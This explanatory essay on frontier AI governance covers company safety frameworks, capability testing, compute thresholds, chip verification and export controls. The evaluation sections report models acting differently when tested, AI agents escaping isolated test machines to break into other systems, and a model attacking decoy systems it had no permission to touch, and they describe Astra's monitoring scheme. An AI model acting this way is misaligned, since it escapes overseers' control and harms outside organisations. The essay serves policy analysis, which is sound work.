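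OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which contained a list of risk categories, a scorecard for each model and rules on who decides. The scorecard had four levels, from low to critical, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. OpenAI scored risks before and after safeguards and set one ceiling for releasing a model and another for training it further. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the separate ceilings in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

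A new Preparedness team at OpenAI would run the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company would review the team's reports. OpenAI's leadership would decide, but the board could reverse the decision. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) described this power as a veto over the chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI simplified the scheme in April 2025, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two remaining thresholds. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during its development. The advisory group still makes recommendations to the leadership, which makes the decisions. A board committee formed in May 2024 oversees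 major releases, according to OpenAI's progress report for the AI summit in Paris (OpenAI, 2025).

Both policies specified a capability, a threshold and a consequence, which the open letters of 2023 mostly had not done. But they left each company to check its own models, even though it had a commercial interest in selling them.

### The biological weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic first developed its ASL-3 tests for biology. A model would reach the misuse threshold if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk when people had only sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. It expected the added risk to come first from attackers without state backing.

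A model would also count as ASL-3 if further work, at less than 1% of its training cost, could bring it over the capability threshold. This clause covers theft, since someone who stole the weights could cheaply fine-tune away the model's refusals. The test therefore had to measure the model's knowledge and abilities regardless of what it had learned to refuse.

Anthropic was still developing the tests with biosecurity experts when it published the policy. It planned to run them in stages, perhaps with a simple multiple-choice test first and a more thorough one only for models that did well. Earlier tests of this kind had put a model similar to Claude 2 clearly below ASL-3.

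The safety margin was there because a model improves continuously during training but thorough tests are slow, so a model could become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in method), and at least every three months. It also aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

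Suppose, for illustration, that the danger point is at 600 units and tests should raise the alarm from 100 units onward. In the worst case, a test at 99 units finds nothing and the next one comes at 396. That test raises the alarm, and while staff finish the evaluation, training could grow by another factor of about 1.5 before reaching the danger point.

If Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security measures ready when a test raised an alarm, it would switch them on and continue training. These measures had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the weights, and expensive for a state to do so. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the result. It could resume after finding that the test had been too sensitive, but only with new tests and a revised policy. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights,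 and its executives would consider deleting them.

Release required a further test, this time with the safeguards switched on. Leading experts would spend at least dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously useful help towards a catastrophe, and the model could be released only if they failed. The White House commitments of July 2023 did not make release conditional on passing this kind of red-teaming. Anthropic also promised to detect misuse automatically and said it might run controlled trials comparing people who had the model with similar people who didn't.

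Anthropic made all the decisions internally, and no outsider could order a pause or block a release. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Any change to the policy required the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop the classifiers that now screen requests to Claude and its answers for weapons content. At this threshold, the 2023 commitment did much of what it was meant to do, because it led the company to build safeguards and then required it to run them on a commercial product.

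Anthropic had less success with the margin. After a year, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its policy's change log that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and extended the time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, but the missing buffer mattered because the fourfold testing interval is only safe if the tests give warning early enough.

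### Finding a capability and failing to find one

A test shows that a model can write a program that breaks into a computer if the model does so, but a failure doesn't rule out that ability, because the model might succeed with different instructions, different tools or more attempts.

Even if a model fails a task 100 times in a row, it may still succeed occasionally. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts at that rate would expect about 30 successes.

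The instructions given to the model matter more, and no statistical formula covers them. Researchers discovered the benefit of step-by-step prompting only after GPT-3 had been available for many months. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and they can never be sure they have finished it. Anthropic found that some of its tests before October 2024 had omitted basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also score badly on a weapons test because it declines to answer. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently than they would in real use.

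For these reasons Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Yet a developer that wants to release a model without strong safeguards needs such a limit. In many cases, the outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If a rule restricts a model only after a test has shown the danger, weak testing favours release. Almost no highly capable model would pass a rule that requires the developer to show that the danger is absent.

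Positive results can mislead as well. A model may score well because it saw the questions in its training data. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a developer might train a model to pass a safety test, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, and recommended keeping some tests private. A test may also measure only a stand-in for the real danger. Answering hard questions about viruses falls short of making one, and it would be unethical to let testers make a dangerous virus.

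This last problem undermined the biology threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are also available. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

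Testing for cyber-attacks avoids part of this difficulty, because a tester can watch a model break into real software on an isolated machine. But isolation can fail, and in some 2026 tests AI agents got out and broke into other organisations' systems. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of a similar risk in 2023, that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread might let it spread.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

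In May 2025 Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

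The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on its models that covers any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts will review these reports in certain circumstances.

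Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules had not materialised. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards at higher levels by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

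The argument about security is serious. A company that doesn't withdraw a promise it can't meet must either stop indefinitely while less careful rivals continue, or quietly reinterpret the promise. Withdrawing it openly is at least more honest than reinterpreting it.

But the 2023 policy took rivals into account. Anthropic had expected most revisions to be incremental, and foresaw a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It made the pledge even though commercial competition and slow legislation were already ordinary conditions in 2023. It dropped the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to become hardest, and where a pledge to stop would have mattered most.

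Anthropic had also made smaller retreats. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. It had also promised in 2023 to define tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It added thresholds above ASL-3 in March 2025, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

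Some later changes went in the other direction. In April 2026 Anthropic stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Every company is already free to pause, so stating this is much weaker than accepting an obligation to do so. The outside reviews could be more valuable, because under the earlier policy readers had little besides Anthropic's own account of whether it had complied.

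### OpenAI releases a model at its Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had rated a model Critical under its framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal.

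Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it wrote an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a well-defended operating system.

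These are demonstrations of a capability, so they are much less open to dispute than the biology quizzes. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because its published examples cover a browser and an operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" critical systems. Given the doubt, it chose the stricter rating.

OpenAI began releasing Astra that same week, as GPT-6 Astra. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and organisations doing defensive work were to get them later. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters and account monitoring as a backup. Other software monitored the model for unauthorised actions and could stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these checks might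 interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. It gave the model extremely hard or impossible tasks and placed decoy targets nearby that it could break into as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but Astra might still behave badly in ways these tests didn't detect.

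OpenAI can defend the release by pointing out that its framework never banned models that reach the Critical level. The rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. It had delayed parts of Astra's development, including by pausing training for two weeks, to strengthen those safeguards. It also argues that defenders need capable models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

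The weak point is the word "sufficiently", because the framework as OpenAI describes it sets no acceptable probability of harm and no minimum refusal rate. OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards are good enough, though it profits from the release. An outsider can confirm that OpenAI followed its procedure but can't easily tell what result would have stopped the release.

The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI recognised that Astra might be Critical only after building a version that could do the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use involving tools. From 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Detectors check every token and pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems. If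 these report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Anthropic's 2023 margin was meant to have such measures ready before a model needed them.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson and said in August that it would extend its framework to cover training more fully. It was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

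### Tests that models outgrow

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows another limit, which is that a test can't measure how much more a model could do once it gets everything right. METR had the same problem with its "time horizon" measurements. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for the new model Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

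Such a lower bound is still enough to trigger a rule set at ten hours, and METR served its readers better by stating the limit than by publishing a precise but unreliable number. But if a rule were set at 40 hours, nobody could use this suite to tell whether a model had reached that threshold. Longer tasks would help, but timing a month-long task properly takes a month of skilled work.

Tests go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to write into law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares laws that state a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with laws that set a rule, such as that developers must follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and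 moving towards rules as the science matures.

Their case for principles depends on close oversight by regulators and third parties, because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The record since 2023 supports the need for that oversight. Companies did need room to replace tests that had stopped working, but they also used it to choose which promises to keep. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but it doesn't by itself prevent the company from rewriting a promise that has become burdensome.

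## Training-compute thresholds and controls on chips

Capability evaluations give their most reliable results only after a developer has built a potentially dangerous model. Developers have to plan and pay for training compute in advance, however. The largest training runs also need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can make those chips, which outsiders can count. Regulators in the United States and the European Union therefore used training compute to identify which models deserve attention, and the US government also restricts who may get the chips.

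*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a detailed defence of using training compute to decide which models a rule covers. Compute correlates with what a model can do and costs little to calculate, and a developer can tell before training starts whether a rule will apply. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP can probably also afford to comply, since Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more.

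### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the compute for a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is six.

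Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 405 billion weights takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same data. Meta's Llama 3 models include both sizes, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger one, which it trained on slightly more data. According to Heim and Koessler, an A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would take more than 3,600 years to complete the larger training run.

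Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these models, N counts only the weights in use. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the figure for the 70-billion-weight model.

The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only this stage, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the computing used, and 14% in the largest ordinary case that they knew of. The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain how to read it, also include later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. The EU's approach has held up better. When xAI presented Grok 4 in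 July 2025, it indicated that it had spent about as much computing on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, so a count of pre-training alone would miss about half of such a run.

### The lines that governments drew

Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold in July 2023, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number that October. The order didn't limit training, but it required any company developing or planning to develop a model above the threshold to tell the federal government, report how it protected the weights from theft, and share its red-teaming results. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, also had to report it if very fast connections linked the machines within one data centre. Such a cluster could in theory reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days.

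President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025. Of the two worked examples, the 70-billion-weight model falls below both thresholds. The 405-billion-weight model falls between them, so its developer would have had to notify the Commission but would not have had to report to the US government.

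Compute thresholds also remain in American state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and neither caps the size of a training run.

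A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones. Training compute for leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Heim and Koessler. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. It warns that this growth could strain regulators as well as developers.

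### Why a fixed line decays

The main technical criticism of compute thresholds is that they let through more capable models every year. Researchers keep finding better training methods, model designs and ways of choosing data, so a given capability needs less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026, which is below the EU threshold as well as the American ones.

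The result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that it was falling by a factor of about four each year. The table applies these rates to the three years from 2023 to 2026.

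| Assumed rate | Saving per year | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Worked example above | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 25, and only the slowest rate leaves the capability above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's estimate is based on how well models predicted text up to 2023, so applying it to later years, or to a skill such as finding software flaws, is an extrapolation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the gains appear only in large training runs. If so, small developers have benefited less than the averages suggest.

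DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly a model below a compute threshold can overtake one above it. DeepSeek reported that the model beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama on most benchmarks, five months after Meta's release and with about a tenth of the compute. Meta's model was above the EU's threshold and DeepSeek's was well below it, so a regulator that looked only at compute would have examined the weaker model. The comparison doesn't give a yearly rate of efficiency gains, because Meta had chosen a simple design and some of DeepSeek's techniques were already known.

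Lawmakers can lower the compute threshold as methods improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it automatically, based on how new models score on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money in law for inflation. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, also recommends thresholds that change over time.

There are also good reasons to raise the threshold. As Heim and Koessler point out, regulators may learn that models just above it are harmless. Computing also gets cheaper, so even a fixed threshold will eventually cover start-ups and universities that can't easily afford the paperwork, and a falling one will cover them sooner. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Regulators who want to keep track of everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous skill have to lower it as that skill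 takes less compute to achieve. If they mainly want to look first at the newest and most capable models, they could let the threshold rise with the largest training runs, which would put less burden on everyone else.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, a listed contributor to "Frontier AI Regulation" who then led Cohere's research laboratory, raised a more basic objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. On this view, adjusting the threshold doesn't help much, because no amount of compute marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.

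Later developments support part of her argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to gain capability that a count of training operations misses or barely registers:

- A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best, which takes computing during use and none during training.
- It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and get comparable abilities for far less compute.
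- It can fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1% of the compute that went into pre-training.

A threshold also rewards developers for using these methods. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that companies already have strong commercial reasons to save compute, and that a legal threshold gives them another.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including capability evaluations, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. They add that Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act mostly worked this way, and that Hooker had described such laws inaccurately. They also doubt that developers can easily evade a threshold, since using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. *Pitfalls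 of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a ban on releasing certain models needs careful analysis of its drawbacks and benefits, but that a duty to register large models does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

The filter argument holds for models above the threshold, since the developer of a harmless one only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. It works less well for a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to run the evaluation that would reveal the danger. Hooker's critique is strongest here, and distillation and more efficient training make such cases more likely. The EU AI Act partly closes this gap. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act allows other indicators, including benchmarks, to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can therefore include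 a distilled model that stayed under 10^25 FLOP, provided someone notices it. The California definition provides no way to include such a model.

### Checking training runs on the chips

A compute line also needs someone to verify the count. Developers could simply report their own figures, but a company or government that wanted to cheat would report a false one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for catching cheats, including states, with the inspection of nuclear facilities as the model. Yonadav Shavit was then at Harvard, and Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. The system works as follows:

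1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns each one. This is feasible because so few plants make them.
2. Built-in software on each chip briefly interrupts its work at random moments and saves a copy of the piece of the model it is holding. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy later.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
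4. Inspectors choose chips at random, examine them for physical tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must then show which training run produced each saved piece.
5. By re-running parts of that training, inspectors confirm that the record is genuine, and then check whether the run broke a rule.

The method relies on training being almost repeatable. The same data and settings give nearly the same weights, so a developer would find it very hard to invent a harmless record that matches a saved piece of a forbidden model. The inspections are designed to keep the developer's data and model confidential.

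Inspectors need to find evidence of a forbidden training run on only one chip, so they can check a small sample. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year to train a model with 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip saves a copy of the model's weights every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it saved at least one in the past month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 4% × 95%, or 3.8%, chance of holding evidence. If inspectors check 60 chips over the year, the chance that they find nothing is 0.962^60, or about 10%, so they have about a 90% chance of catching the company.

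Smaller runs are much harder to find because they occupy fewer chips. Finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP at the same company would take 771 inspections a year, and finding one the size of GPT-3's 2020 training run would take 24,300. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million future chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232 inspectors making about 232,000 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

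The staffing looks manageable from these numbers, but the technology was incomplete. Shavit described the paper as a high-level design with open problems. One is that the same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and no simple method could distinguish these from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Another is that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The scheme also cannot control a model after training, because anyone can copy the weights without leaving a trace on the monitored chips.

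Government action since then has been much simpler. US senators were considering proposals on chip tracking in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) mentions reports that the government had hidden trackers in some shipments. A tracker can reveal that a chip has gone to the wrong country but not what the chip is training, so it would provide only the first step of Shavit's scheme.

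### From selling chips to renting them

Export controls use the scarcity of chips more directly, by denying them to certain buyers. Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS tightened the rules a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the agency dropped a limit on how fast chips exchange data and added one on performance density, which made it harder to sell chips redesigned to fall just outside the rule.

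US policy has shifted between tighter and looser controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, if the applicant met certain security requirements.

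Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in other countries instead of buying them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. BIS began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

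A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting access to chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give certain customers access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These customers are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a data centre that already provides such access must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content.

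TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it takes roughly 760 of them to reach 12,000,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of about 750 chips.

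The threshold is low if the concern is a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, 750 of them would need about 133 million seconds, or 4.2 years, of uninterrupted computation to complete the run. In real training, much of a chip's capacity goes unused while it waits for data. At 40% of full speed, which is close to what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, the run would take about 10.6 years. Using 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, could shorten this to a little over five years, but the chips would still be obsolete before the model was ready.

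Training would take less time if it used the chips more efficiently. At 40% of full speed, 750 chips would perform the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example in less than five months and train the 70-billion-weight model in about eight months. TPP measures speed, but the thresholds in the EU and California measure total computation, so a customer with a modest number of chips can reach a large total by running them for longer. The new rule therefore keeps companies far from today's largest training runs but would not stop a company that is willing to wait from matching the capabilities of 2023 models.

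Enforcement relies on data centres knowing who their customers are. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a supplier must consider whether a permitted customer is training models on behalf of a restricted company. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, but a customer can still lie about who owns it.

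The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because nothing was shipped to the user. It had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which the House of Representatives passed but which has not become law. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the power to impose all of the rule. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this renting, which would make companies liable for business they had thought was legal.

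The chip rule answers the four questions that any guardrail has to answer, because it states a quantity, a threshold, a consequence and a party responsible for checking. However, it distinguishes customers by nationality, regardless of what they train. An American company could train a dangerous model on a million chips without triggering the rule, while a supplier would need a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company that wanted to train a harmless translation model.

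### Volunteers' computers and distributed training

All these controls assume that large training runs need large numbers of data-centre chips. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, disputed this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He claimed that limits on training compute are "impossible to enforce" because people around the world can link their computers over the internet. He pointed out that gaming graphics cards can train models, that more of the world's computing power was used for games than for AI, and that volunteers had already pooled their machines for scientific projects such as Folding@home.

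Enough gaming cards exist for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If each card averaged 30 trillion useful operations per second over a year of part-time use, the run would need about 106,000 cards, a small fraction of those in use.

Communication is the harder problem. In ordinary training, each machine works on different data, and all of them combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each machine would have to send 144 gigabytes per step. That would take more than three hours on a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Memory is also a problem, because the weights alone would fill several of the largest gaming cards, and splitting one copy of a model between homes requires even more communication.

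Researchers have greatly reduced the communication needed to train a model across several sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in late 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In experiments with eight sites, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Later projects also compress the data they send.

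The results are impressive but well below the legal thresholds. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the formula, this took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant AI reported training Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, with participants free to join or leave. This took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about 1/20 of the EU's threshold and 1/200 of 10^26.

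INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both ran on servers with data-centre chips, not on gaming computers. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s. These projects show that training no longer has to happen in one building, but not that hobbyists can train a frontier model at home.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines, because they can generate answers separately and only some of them need to adjust the weights. In May 2025 Prime Intellect used contributors' machines around the world to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights. As reinforcement learning makes up more of total training, scattered computers become more useful, although someone still has to provide a good starting model.

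Howard's claim was too strong for 2023 and is still too strong for limits at 10^26 FLOP, but the trend supports it. An eightfold increase in about 16 months is close to fivefold a year, and at that rate training over the internet would reach 10^26 FLOP around the second half of 2029. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on only two projects. The largest centralised runs are also growing, so volunteers might reach a fixed threshold and still be behind the frontier.

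Howard also argued that effective control would require surveillance of personal computers. Shavit had rejected such surveillance on ethical grounds and accepted that his scheme therefore can't detect training runs small enough for unmonitored hardware. A limit of this kind could still slow the most expensive projects, but it could not permanently keep a capability out of reach once it became cheap to develop.

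For now, a company or state that spreads a training run across rented data-centre chips is a more plausible evader than a crowd of gamers. Twenty data centres with 750 H100s each (15,000 in total) could perform 10^26 operations in a little over six months at 40% of full speed. No published training run over the internet has joined clusters of that size, and communication between them would slow the work somewhat. The November 2026 rule addresses this tactic by adding together "linked data centers", which are separate sites that operate as a single pool. But if the customer links the sites with its own software and rents from twenty unrelated companies under different names, each company sees only an ordinary client below the threshold.

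## Pauses and licences

Most of the measures described so far let developers decide whether to train or release a model. A pause temporarily removes that choice, and a licensing system requires developers to get a public authority's permission. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither, but two leading companies had halted parts of their own work, and the US government had used export law to require a licence for two models.

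### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Work on existing systems could continue. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the most advanced projects increased their compute. The letter said that point had already come.

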